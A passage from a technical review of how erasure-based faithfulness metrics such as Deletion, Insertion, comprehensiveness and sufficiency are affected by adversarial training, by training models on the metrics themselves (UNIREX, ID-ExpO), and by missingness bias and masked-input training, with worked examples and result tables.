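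The AdvProp networks provide a better control. They resisted the paper's attacks, but their average confidence was 0.90 and 0.91, about the same as the ordinary ResNet-50's. Their Deletion scores were 0.121 and 0.112, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.108 and about twice the robust network's 0.057. Resisting attacks without losing confidence therefore did not improve Deletion scores. However, the attack may have been a weak test of these two networks, because their accuracy under attack (74 and 69 per cent) was suspiciously close to their accuracy on clean images (77 per cent).

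In these results, Insertion and AOPC favour the ordinary networks but Deletion favours the adversarially trained ones, so erasure metrics do not all penalise robustness. The Deletion advantage disappears if robustness comes without lower confidence, as it apparently does with AdvProp.

Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using Deletion and Insertion to compare models whose confidence levels differ, but they recommend ResNet-50 as the most explainable architecture partly because of its average rank over four metrics, two of which are Deletion and Insertion. AlexNet, one of the least confident architectures, ranks first on Deletion and last on both localization metrics.

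### What remains after adjusting for confidence

Dividing by confidence removes much of the robust networks' advantage on Deletion, but they still lead in four of the five architectures. On Insertion, it reverses the result, so the robust networks lead in all five.

Which network leads on Insertion depends on the attribution method. After the same division, the robust network is ahead in all 15 comparisons with gradient-based methods and all five with Meaningful Perturbation. With the other five methods, the ordinary network is ahead in 19 of 23. This is close to the localization results, where only gradient-based methods improved. The agreement supports the view that adversarial training makes gradient-based heatmaps more accurate, because their advantage appears both in a test that uses human-drawn boxes and in one that uses the network's own output.

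The results for the methods that did not improve show signs of deletion fragility. For RISE on ResNet-50, dividing by confidence gives Deletion scores of 0.12 for the ordinary network and 0.09 for the robust one, and Insertion scores of 0.92 and 0.84. A less accurate heatmap would tend to raise the Deletion score and lower the Insertion score, whereas a network that reacts more strongly to any missing pixels would have lower scores on both, as the robust network does here.

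This is only a hint, because confidence affects a curve's shape as well as its height. Like the earlier two-word classifier, a more confident network can lose some of its evidence before its probability falls much. The division also uses averages for whole networks instead of correcting each image. Random-order scores might have settled the question, but Nourelahi and colleagues don't report any.

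Measuring accuracy instead of probability also reduces the influence of confidence. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks using ROAD, a deletion test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. ROAD tracks accuracy, and they tested only images that all their networks classified correctly. Their description suggests that they calculated AOPC from the accuracy curves, in which case every network started at 100 per cent.

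| Dataset | Plain gradient, ordinary and adversarial | Integrated Gradients, ordinary and adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.49 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.40 |

AOPC rose in three comparisons, stayed level in one and fell slightly in two. The gains are evidence that the gradient-based heatmaps improved, because lower confidence cannot easily explain them. But the gains could also come from the networks being fragile or relying on fewer pixels. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training concentrated the heatmaps on fewer pixels in all six comparisons, but more concentrated heatmaps did not always score better. The largest increase in concentration was for the plain gradient on Fashion-MNIST, where AOPC fell. In a separate study, 65 graduate students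 rated the adversarially trained networks' heatmaps as more informative and trustworthy, but those ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### EvalAttAI

In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should stop removing pixels altogether, because removal makes images unfamiliar to the network and because Deletion and Insertion contradict each other. In their CIFAR-10 tests, every attribution method except Grad-CAM beat a random order on Deletion, and only Grad-CAM beat it on Insertion.

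This contradiction is weaker evidence than it appears. Their Deletion test removed at most 45 per cent of the pixels and their Insertion test restored at most 45 per cent, so the first used images that were more than half intact and the second used images that were more than half blank. A heatmap could do well on one test and poorly on the other. They also applied Grad-CAM to the network's first layer instead of the usual late layer, which makes its results hard to compare with those of Nourelahi and colleagues.

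Their alternative metric adds a small multiple of the heatmap to the image and repeats the step:

new image = current image + 0.1 × heatmap

A heatmap counts as more faithful if the network's accuracy falls quickly. Each network's results were rescaled so that a heatmap of random noise always scored 1, to adjust for some networks being more easily disturbed by any change.

The paper compares three networks: an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. It tests them with six attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets of colon tissue, skin and blood cells. No network did best across all methods and datasets. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, consistently beat random noise. The Bayesian network scored best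 with the plain gradient, and the paper concludes that Bayesian networks are more explainable with that method.

The metric is biased towards gradients. The gradient is by definition the direction in which a very small step of a given size changes the output most. Adding it to the image with the sign that lowers the correct class's score amounts to a simple adversarial attack. Nielsen and colleagues expected the plain gradient to be the most faithful method and treat its success as confirmation, but it would score well on this metric even if it explained the prediction poorly.

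Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for a linear model, the heatmap that scores best on Deletion depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. If the evaluator sets a pixel to zero, the score changes by the pixel's weight times its value, so methods that multiply the two, such as Integrated Gradients, are optimal. If the evaluator adds random noise instead, the change depends only on the pixel's weight, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. These are the two methods that did best on EvalAttAI, which also adds something to each pixel.

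A model's sensitivity to a pixel can differ from the pixel's contribution to a prediction. Suppose a model's score is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5. The whole score of 5 comes from x₂, but a small change to x₁ has three times the effect of the same change to x₂. EvalAttAI would favour a heatmap that ranks x₁ first, although x₁ contributed nothing to this prediction.

The metric also uses the same multiplier for every heatmap, so a heatmap with larger values alters the image more. This affects comparisons between networks because smoother networks tend to have smaller gradients. The random-noise baseline has a fixed size and does not correct for these differences in size.

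None of the three networks was adversarially trained, so the experiment does not test whether that training helps. Adversarial training trains a network to resist small changes to an image, like those EvalAttAI makes. An adversarially trained network might therefore score badly on EvalAttAI and well on Deletion, again without any change in how accurately its heatmaps describe it.

### What replaces the missing pixels

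Two equally confident networks may still react differently to the grey, black or blurred patches that an evaluator substitutes for missing pixels. Recent studies show how much the choice of replacement can change a score. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a network to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, then calculated Deletion with four kinds of replacement. Their "black" and "white" were darker and brighter than anything in the test scans. Attention masking, which is possible only in transformer networks, stops the network from using a patch instead of painting over it. The table gives their scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the network's attention weights.

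| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The score for random order varies from 0.355 to 0.512 on the same network and test scans. Grad-CAM beats random order by only 0.008 with black patches but by 0.176 with attention masking. The two attribution methods also switch rank, but the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty from 116 test scans.

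The black patches probably overwhelmed the network. If it gave the same three probabilities for every damaged scan, its average score over the three classes would be one third, regardless of the heatmap. The black-patch scores are all close to that value. Yet on Deletion alone, random order with black patches (0.355) scores better than Grad-SAM, a real attribution method, with attention masking (0.412).

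Poolpol and colleagues tested a single network, so they don't show how often this problem changes a comparison between networks. But if black patches disrupt one network's predictions and not another's, the first can get a better Deletion score for any heatmap, including a random one. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, give examples in which deleting or blurring random pixels changes a standard network's prediction while most of the picture remains recognizable. In their experiments on four networks, scores based on the usual pixel replacements often failed to separate real heatmaps from random ones.

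Cohen and colleagues propose using an image generator to repaint the highlighted region as the network's second most likely class. The heatmap gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class. The usual tests ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks, but the repainting test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. The researchers suspect that SmoothGrad benefited in the usual tests from scattering its important pixels across the image, which damages the picture more widely.

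Picard and colleagues found that a standard network confidently assigned classes to most of the supposedly blank images that evaluators use, an example of missingness bias. They recommend a separate replacement image for each network, designed to produce no activity in its second-to-last layer. This gives each network a blank that is closer to neutral for it, but the networks are no longer tested on the same damaged images, which creates a new problem for comparing them.

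Researchers still compare networks on unadjusted scores. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a small transformer explained by its attention weights had a Deletion score less than half that of either of two convolutional network families, and calls this the most faithful result. The networks and their explanation methods both differ, so the lower score could reflect a better heatmap, lower confidence or a stronger reaction to missing pixels.

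## Training a model on the faithfulness score itself

Adversarial training can change erasure scores as a side effect, but some researchers put the score into the training objective itself. This is the most direct test of whether erasure metrics reward brittleness, because the model will learn any easy way to raise the score.

### The two losses in UNIREX

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) trains a text classifier to score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency while it learns its task. The highlighted words can come from an attribution method or from an extractor, a network that learns to pick out the words that people marked as evidence.

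Let L be the ordinary classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Let R be the highlighted words and m a margin that the developer chooses. The two extra losses are:

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, L(x) − L(x without R)) + m

sufficiency loss = max(−m, L(R alone) − L(x)) + m

Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 for the full text and 0.4 without the highlighted words. L is 0.223 for the full text and 0.916 for the cut text, a difference of −0.693. With a margin of 1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.307. If training lowers the second probability to 0.2, the difference becomes −1.386, which is below −1, so the loss is 0 and lowering the probability further doesn't reduce it. Without the margin, the loss would keep falling towards minus infinity as the probability approached zero, and it could outweigh the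 classification loss.

Chan and colleagues average both losses over the five cut sizes that ERASER uses, so a classifier can't satisfy them by reacting to cuts of only one size.

When the two losses have equal weight and neither has reached its margin, L(x) cancels out of their sum, leaving L(R alone) − L(x without R), which depends only on the damaged texts. The ERASER wrapper maximized the same contrast, using probabilities instead of logarithms.

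Selecting the top few words is not differentiable, so in most versions of UNIREX these losses cannot change the highlights. Instead, they adjust the classifier so that its behaviour fits the highlights it is given. The exception is a version where the classifier and extractor share most of their network.

### Higher scores from the same highlights

Chan and colleagues tested UNIREX on five datasets using BigBird, a language model that can read long texts. UNIREX improved on the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9 per cent, but that figure combines faithfulness scores with task performance and similarity to human highlights. Among methods that did not learn from human highlights, the improvement was 9.2 per cent.

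Chan and colleagues isolated the effect of the two faithfulness losses by training a separate extractor on human highlights, with and without applying those losses to the classifier. The table lists the results without the losses first. The third column shows how closely the extractor's ranking matches the human highlights, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with human highlights | Accuracy or F1 |
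|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.142, 0.319 | 0.255, 0.167 | 84.4, 85.8 | 94.9, 93.8 |
| Movies (film reviews) | 0.024, 0.283 | 0.238, 0.216 | 94.3, 93.7 | 95.8, 94.3 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.180, 0.293 | 0.390, 0.321 | 76.1, 76.4 | 64.1, 62.5 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.127, 0.135 | 0.322, 0.165 | 71.8, 71.9 | 69.9, 67.5 |
| e-SNLI (sentence relations) | 0.311, 0.335 | 0.371, 0.346 | 87.9, 87.0 | 90.8, 90.5 |

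Both scores improved on all five datasets, while task performance fell by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The faithfulness losses did not update the extractor, and its highlights matched the human ones about equally well with and without those losses. The gains therefore came from changes in the classifier. It may have come to rely on the highlighted words, in which case the highlights now explain its predictions better, or it may have learned to fail when those words are missing.

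The gains with Integrated Gradients need a different caution, because the explanations were imprecise. On SST, comprehensiveness rose from 0.119 for an ordinary classifier to 0.292 for a UNIREX one, and sufficiency improved from 0.258 to 0.171. To save time, Chan and colleagues approximated Integrated Gradients with only three steps between the blank and the real input. With 1,000 steps, the ordinary classifier scored 0.278 and 0.195. Computing the explanation more precisely, without changing the model, thus achieved 92 per cent of the gain in comprehensiveness and 72 per cent of the gain in sufficiency. UNIREX might also have scored better with 1,000 steps, but Chan and colleagues did not test this.

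### What the loss rewards

The comprehensiveness loss falls whenever confidence falls after the highlighted words have gone, whatever the cause. Consider a classifier whose internal score is 2.2, half from the highlighted words and half from the rest of the text. The logistic function turns 2.2, 1.1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50. Training could change this classifier in several ways without affecting its answer on intact text:

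| Classifier | Full text | Without highlighted words | Highlighted words alone | Highlighted words replaced by natural, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gets the whole score from the highlighted words | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Subtracts 1.1 from the score of any cut text | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Subtracts 1.1 if highlighted words are missing, adds 1.1 if the others are | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

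All three altered classifiers have a comprehensiveness of 0.40. Sufficiency reveals the classifier that fails on any cut text but, as with the ERASER wrapper, not the one that fails selectively. The last column reveals the selective one, because the replacement leaves no sign of damage for it to detect. An evaluator who reports only the two ERASER scores would miss it.

Chan and colleagues' variants show part of this pattern. Using the version with a shared network, they trained one classifier with only the comprehensiveness loss, one with only the sufficiency loss and one with both. On SST, the comprehensiveness loss alone gave the best comprehensiveness (0.350) but poor sufficiency (0.310), the combination that fragility tends to produce. With both losses, comprehensiveness fell to 0.302 and sufficiency improved to 0.113. The sufficiency loss therefore discourages a classifier from failing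 on every cut text.

### ID-ExpO

Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024) applied the same idea to the Insertion and Deletion metrics in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*. Their method, ID-ExpO, fine-tunes a trained network so that its LIME, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM explanations score better on these metrics.

Insertion and Deletion normally use hard masks, in which each pixel is either kept or replaced. A tiny change in a pixel's importance then has no effect until the pixel crosses the cut-off, so the score gives training no useful gradient. ID-ExpO blends the two values instead:

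new pixel = r × original pixel + (1 − r) × background

The weight r rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the pixel's importance passes the cut-off. A pixel exactly at the cut-off is half original and half background. Deletion swaps the two weights.

The training objective adds two terms to the classification loss:

insertion term = −average of log p(image with only the top pixels)

deletion term = average of log [p(image without the top pixels) / p(full image)]

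The deletion term has the same form as the difference inside UNIREX's comprehensiveness loss, but without a margin. Yoshikawa and Iwata limit its influence by weighting it at most 0.1 and by considering accuracy when choosing between trained networks. Unlike most versions of UNIREX, ID-ExpO also sends gradients through the explanation method, so training can change the heatmap as well as the network's response to the mask.

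They tested the method on two datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and six of numerical tables. ID-ExpO had the best Insertion and Deletion scores in nearly every comparison, with Grad-CAM on STL-10 the main exception. In a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images explained by Grad-CAM, ID-ExpO improved both scores on 57.8 per cent of images, compared with 34.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. It worsened both on 6.9 per cent, compared with 11.1 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

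Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when the scores covered the top half of the pixels and the selection rule favoured accuracy. Image accuracy fell when the scores covered only the top 30 per cent, which Yoshikawa and Iwata attribute to forcing the network to predict from too little of the image. Accuracy also fell on some of the tabular datasets with KernelSHAP.

They also scored an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Its Insertion and Deletion scores were 0.282 and 0.433 with Grad-CAM, and 0.456 and 0.222 with LIME. ID-ExpO did much better on Insertion and at least as well on Deletion. They conclude from this that ID-ExpO improves faithfulness more than adversarial training does, at least for these two explanation methods.

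The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The ID-ExpO network was a smaller ResNet-18 trained on the scores being compared, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than the robust network's 85.4 per cent. Yoshikawa and Iwata report no average confidence for either network, so lower confidence may again explain part of the robust network's poor Insertion scores.

### Missing controls

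Neither paper reports random-deletion curves for the same network before and after training, or accuracy under unrelated corruption such as typing errors or image noise. Neither tests explanations on inputs where the important features are known in advance, for example because the researchers planted a word that decides the label.

Chan and colleagues do include random highlights, but as a training condition. They trained separate classifiers to depend on different highlights, then scored each classifier with the same kind of highlights. These are the results on SST:

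| Training and highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8 |
| UNIREX, random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1 |
| UNIREX, words that people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8 |
| UNIREX, words that people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5 |
| UNIREX, Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0 |

After UNIREX training, even random highlights had better comprehensiveness than three-step Integrated Gradients had on the ordinary classifier. Their sufficiency was worse, which again suggests fragility. Highlighting the words that people did not mark gave a similar result. But the ordinary classifier has no random-deletion score, so we can't tell how much training raised the model's sensitivity to missing words. The classifier trained with Integrated Gradients doesn't have one either.

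The closest thing to a corruption test is accuracy on reviews from other websites. The ordinary SST classifier was right on 92.5 per cent of Yelp reviews and 91.1 per cent of Amazon reviews. UNIREX with Integrated Gradients was less than a point below the ordinary classifier on SST, but scored only 83.9 per cent on Yelp and 77.9 per cent on Amazon. With random highlights, the figures were 86.3 and 81.5 per cent. This suggests that the losses can make a classifier less reliable on intact but unfamiliar text. The evidence is weak, because the results for Integrated Gradients varied by about 13 points over only three training runs. UNIREX with a separate extractor scored 92.4 and 89.4 per cent, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable.

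Chan and colleagues also asked people to judge the highlights, but such ratings measure plausibility.

Yoshikawa and Iwata also used a more useful check, called sensitivity-n. They removed four random patches from an image and tested whether the fall in confidence correlated with the total importance that the explanation gave those patches. ID-ExpO improved this correlation on both image datasets, although it was not trained to do so. Losing a fixed amount of confidence whenever anything was missing would not improve the correlation, because adding the same amount to every fall leaves it unchanged. The result is therefore evidence against simple deletion fragility. It doesn't rule out greater reliance on a few patches, and a correlation does not show how far confidence fell under random removal.

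Their argument about missingness bias is less convincing. They reason that ID-ExpO should make the network less sensitive to the mask itself because it trains on masked images, much as training on random masks does. That is plausible for the insertion term, which rewards correct predictions on partly blank images, but the deletion term rewards a loss of confidence when the important pixels are masked. They did not measure which effect dominates.

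*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* does test trained classifiers outside the erasure metrics. It trains a small classifier to align its Integrated Gradients scores with word scores partly derived from larger language models, and reports better explanations and better performance under adversarial attack. These results are evidence about adversarial robustness, but they don't show whether training makes the classifier more fragile when words are deleted.

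### Optimizing the explanation instead

A researcher can avoid these doubts by freezing the model's weights and searching for the explanation with the best score. The search then cannot make the model more brittle, more confident or more dependent on a few features.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* uses beam search to find explanations that score well on the metrics. For a fixed RoBERTa sentiment classifier, these explanations had an average comprehensiveness of 0.740 and sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME and 0.218 and 0.212 for random order. Zhou and Shah worried that the search might find words whose removal merely confused the model, as an adversarial attack would. They found no strong evidence of this, and the explanations performed competitively in tests with known ground truth.

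In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) replaced the search with a second network that learns to rank the pixels for a frozen image classifier. During training, their method, Ra-NEM, picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others with black, a blurred copy of the image or noise. The second network's loss is lower when the frozen classifier still gives a high probability to its original prediction. Varying k teaches the network to produce a complete ranking instead of one good subset. They measured that the trained network takes about 0.004 seconds to explain a new image, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE.

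They measured faithfulness as the Insertion score minus the Deletion score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 across four classifiers, and RISE averaged 0.422. Ra-NEM was best on three of the classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where it trailed RISE by 0.139. They suspect that the second network sometimes points to the wrong part of an image because it predicts a ranking without checking it against the classifier's output.

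Two more tests support the method. Ra-NEM had to replace only 16.8 per cent of the input to change a ResNet-50's prediction, compared with 24.2 per cent for RISE. When Møller and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights, the new explanations had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.051), so Ra-NEM was not outlining the main object regardless of the classifier.

A fixed model can still be fragile already, and an optimizer may find the pixels whose removal disrupts it most. On ConvNeXt, another convolutional network, Ra-NEM's score varied from 0.261 with blurring to 0.466 with black pixels. It stayed ahead of RISE and Integrated Gradients with each replacement, which is reassuring about the ranking of methods. But none of Møller and colleagues' main tests uses ground-truth features, so the results don't establish that the highest-scoring heatmap most accurately shows how the classifier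 handles an intact image.

### Do better scores go with better models?

If a good sufficiency score meant that an explanation had captured the right evidence, teaching a model to attend to that evidence might also improve its predictions. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this with human highlights. They used six text datasets, divided into 14 tasks, and four small language models. For each combination, they calculated the sufficiency of the human highlights, then trained a second version of the model with an extra loss that pulled its attention towards the highlighted words.

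The extra training raised average performance on six of the 14 tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. The gains were consistent across training runs in only ten of these 27 cases. BERT's largest gain was a 14 per cent rise in F1 score on recognizing arguments about topics absent from its training data.

Sufficiency did not predict where the training would help. BERT tended to gain more on datasets where sufficiency was better, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.33), and the other models showed at most weak correlations. On individual texts, BERT and GPT-Neo were more often right when the highlights had *worse* sufficiency. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects how much the surrounding words affect the prediction, and they propose renaming it "contextual impact".

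Arithmetic may explain part of that reversal. They calculated sufficiency from the probability of the correct label. If a two-class model misclassifies the full text, that probability starts below 0.5, so it cannot fall by more than that. Only a text the model classifies correctly can show a larger drop. The texts with the worst sufficiency will therefore tend to be ones the model gets right, whatever the quality of the highlights.

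The study used highlights made by people and applied its extra loss to attention instead of the erasure score, so it doesn't test UNIREX directly. But it does weaken the assumption that better sufficiency indicates a better model. UNIREX's results with a separate extractor also weaken that assumption, because sufficiency improved on every dataset while task performance fell.

### The case for changing the model

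UNIREX changes the classifier to fit the explanation, which is not a flaw in itself. Faithfulness is a match between the two, and a developer who deploys the retrained classifier needs an accurate explanation of that classifier, not the original. If the retrained classifier really does depend on a few highlighted words, a short explanation can account for most of its behaviour. In the two linear toy models, the top feature supplies 70 per cent of the concentrated model's output and 40 per cent of the other's, so a reader who looks at only that feature learns more about the concentrated model.

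Training the classifier on cut texts also exposes it to the kind of inputs the evaluator uses, which meets the training condition that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets for faithfulness.

A stricter design, the select-then-predict system, gives the classifier only the selected words, so the others cannot influence it once the selection is made. Sufficiency is then perfect by construction, without a loss that rewards failure, but performance can drop sharply. Chan and colleagues tested one such system, FRESH, with words selected by Integrated Gradients. It scored only 1.3 points below an ordinary classifier on Movies, but 78.8 per cent against the ordinary classifier's 93.8 on SST, and 24.8 against 63.6 on CoS-E.

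UNIREX avoids most of that drawback by letting the classifier read the whole text, but this removes the guarantee. No one has tested whether its classifiers depend on the highlighted words when the text is complete. Replacing those words with natural, neutral wording would test this directly.

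## Training or calibrating models on masked inputs

The losses in UNIREX and ID-ExpO reward a model for losing confidence when important features are removed. Other researchers have done the opposite, training or adjusting models so that missing features affect their predictions less. Their results help test whether fragility inflates erasure scores. If it does, comprehensiveness should fall as a model becomes less fragile, even if its explanations stay just as accurate.

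### How masking can change a diagnosis

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. It still detects the tumour when given only some of the relevant patches. But when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible, the prediction flips to "healthy". An erasure metric would treat those irrelevant patches as important. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

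This is missingness bias, and Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. Let P(k) be the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class k, and Q(k) the share of masked inputs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

missingness bias = the sum, over all classes k, of Q(k) × log [Q(k) / P(k)]

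Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90 per cent "healthy" after masking. The bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias depends only on the share of scans given each label, so it would be zero if those shares stayed the same, even if the classifier reversed its answer on every scan. A low bias therefore rules out a drift towards one class, but not deletion fragility.

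The term "missingness bias" comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which resemble a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. A vision transformer, which can process an image with patches left out rather than blacked out, kept its original predictions much longer.

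Jain and colleagues then retrained the ResNet on images with a random half of the patches missing, which greatly reduced the problem. They tested both versions with four LIME rankings of the patches: the network's own, one from a network with the same architecture but a different random seed, one from the vision transformer, and a random one. All four rankings flipped predictions at about the same rate on the ordinary ResNet, but on the retrained one, the network's own ranking flipped them fastest.

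Reducing fragility therefore made the test better at telling explanations apart. But an evaluator who compared the two networks only by how soon their predictions flipped would probably prefer the ordinary network, even though the test could not distinguish a real explanation from random patches there.

### Retraining after deletion

The ROAR benchmark deals with unfamiliar inputs by retraining the classifier after removing pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5 per cent.

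Hooker and colleagues used a simulation to show how the collapse in accuracy without retraining can mislead an evaluator. They created data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the 12 uninformative ones first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quite quickly without retraining, so a completely wrong ranking looked informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

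But because ROAR tests a new network, it can also give a correct explanation a bad score. Suppose a classifier recognizes boats by a photographer's watermark, and an explanation correctly highlights the watermark. After ROAR removes it, a new network can learn to recognize the boats themselves and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation looks useless. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That is reasonable, but it means ROAR provides little evidence about the explanation unless accuracy falls.

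In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem for text with Recursive ROAR, which recalculates the importance scores after each round of masking and retraining. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a new classifier can still use "liked" after ROAR masks "great". When the scores are recalculated, a faithful attribution method should pick out "liked". Recursive ROAR reproduced the correct removal order in the 16-feature simulation, while ordinary ROAR did not. On a dataset of hospital records about diabetes, the gradient method beat random masking only with recalculated scores.

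### Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, wanted to test the explained model itself, so they prepared it for masked inputs. They object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's reaction to inputs unlike that data depends partly on other things. They accept that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features causes the drop in confidence.

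They illustrate this with a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, an evaluator replaces it with a mask token, so every score depends on the model's prediction for an input containing only a mask token. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so this prediction and the importance scores depend largely on the model's starting weights and training settings.

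Counterfactual training, their remedy, adds a damaged copy of every text to each training batch. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens and has the same label as the original. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing tokens, by deleting a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of each text and measuring the loss of accuracy:

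- blocking the model's attention to the token
- substituting a mask token
- cutting the token out and closing the gap
- replacing the token's numerical representation with zeros
- averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words from a language model

For models with ordinary training, blocking attention and mask tokens did the least damage. Zeros were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on film-review sentences. Plausible replacement words produce the most natural text, but they were often more than 10 points worse than the best method. That comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers took a majority vote over ten random deletions for the other four methods but used only one for replacement words, to save computing time. A natural replacement can also change a sentence's meaning, in which case a different prediction may be correct.

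Counterfactual training raised BERT's accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points on SNLI, a dataset of sentence relations, and almost erased the differences between removal methods. (The researchers did not train with replacement words, which would have taken too long.)

The table shows the erasure scores in percentage points, with ordinary training first and counterfactual training second. Lower sufficiency is better. "Search" is the researchers' own method, which starts from random sets of words and swaps words whenever that improves the score.

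| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, search | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2, 75.3 | 88.0, 86.2 | 20.0, 27.1 | −1.7, 14.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0, 36.3 | 72.8, 47.8 | 2.2, −1.6 | −1.2, −3.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6, 34.0 | 56.3, 38.7 | −16.1, −14.9 | −20.8, −20.3 |
| FEVER | 33.9, 22.1 | 37.7, 24.1 | −0.2, 0.4 | −2.0, −3.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8, 28.6 | 40.0, 27.0 | −5.2, −5.9 | −10.2, −9.8 |
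| SST-2 | 52.4, 45.8 | 56.3, 49.3 | 2.0, 5.9 | −0.9, 2.7 |

Comprehensiveness fell in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 25 points. On SST-2, the researchers tried every possible explanation for sentences short enough to allow it, and the best attainable comprehensiveness fell from 56.3 to 49.3. Worse explanations can't account for that drop, because no explanation of the new model could have reached the old score.

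More surprisingly, training on fragments made sufficiency on SNLI worse, although practice might be expected to help. The best sufficiency that the search could find went from −1.7 to 14.2. Hase and colleagues suggest that it is easier to find words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model has never trained on such fragments. Poor sufficiency is therefore a less reliable sign of fragility when someone has searched for the explanation, because the search can exploit the model's erratic reactions to move its confidence up or down.

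By contrast, the sufficiency of Integrated Gradients improved on all five datasets where the researchers tested it, and its comprehensiveness on SNLI rose from 34.0 to 43.2, so the training may have made some explanations more accurate.

Hase and colleagues think it is a mistake to prefer the ordinary models because they seem easier to explain. Their results support this view, but the paper doesn't report the models' average confidence or the scores for a single random deletion. (Their "random search" keeps the best of many random explanations.) Lower confidence on intact texts could explain some of the fall in comprehensiveness.

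### Masked fine-tuning

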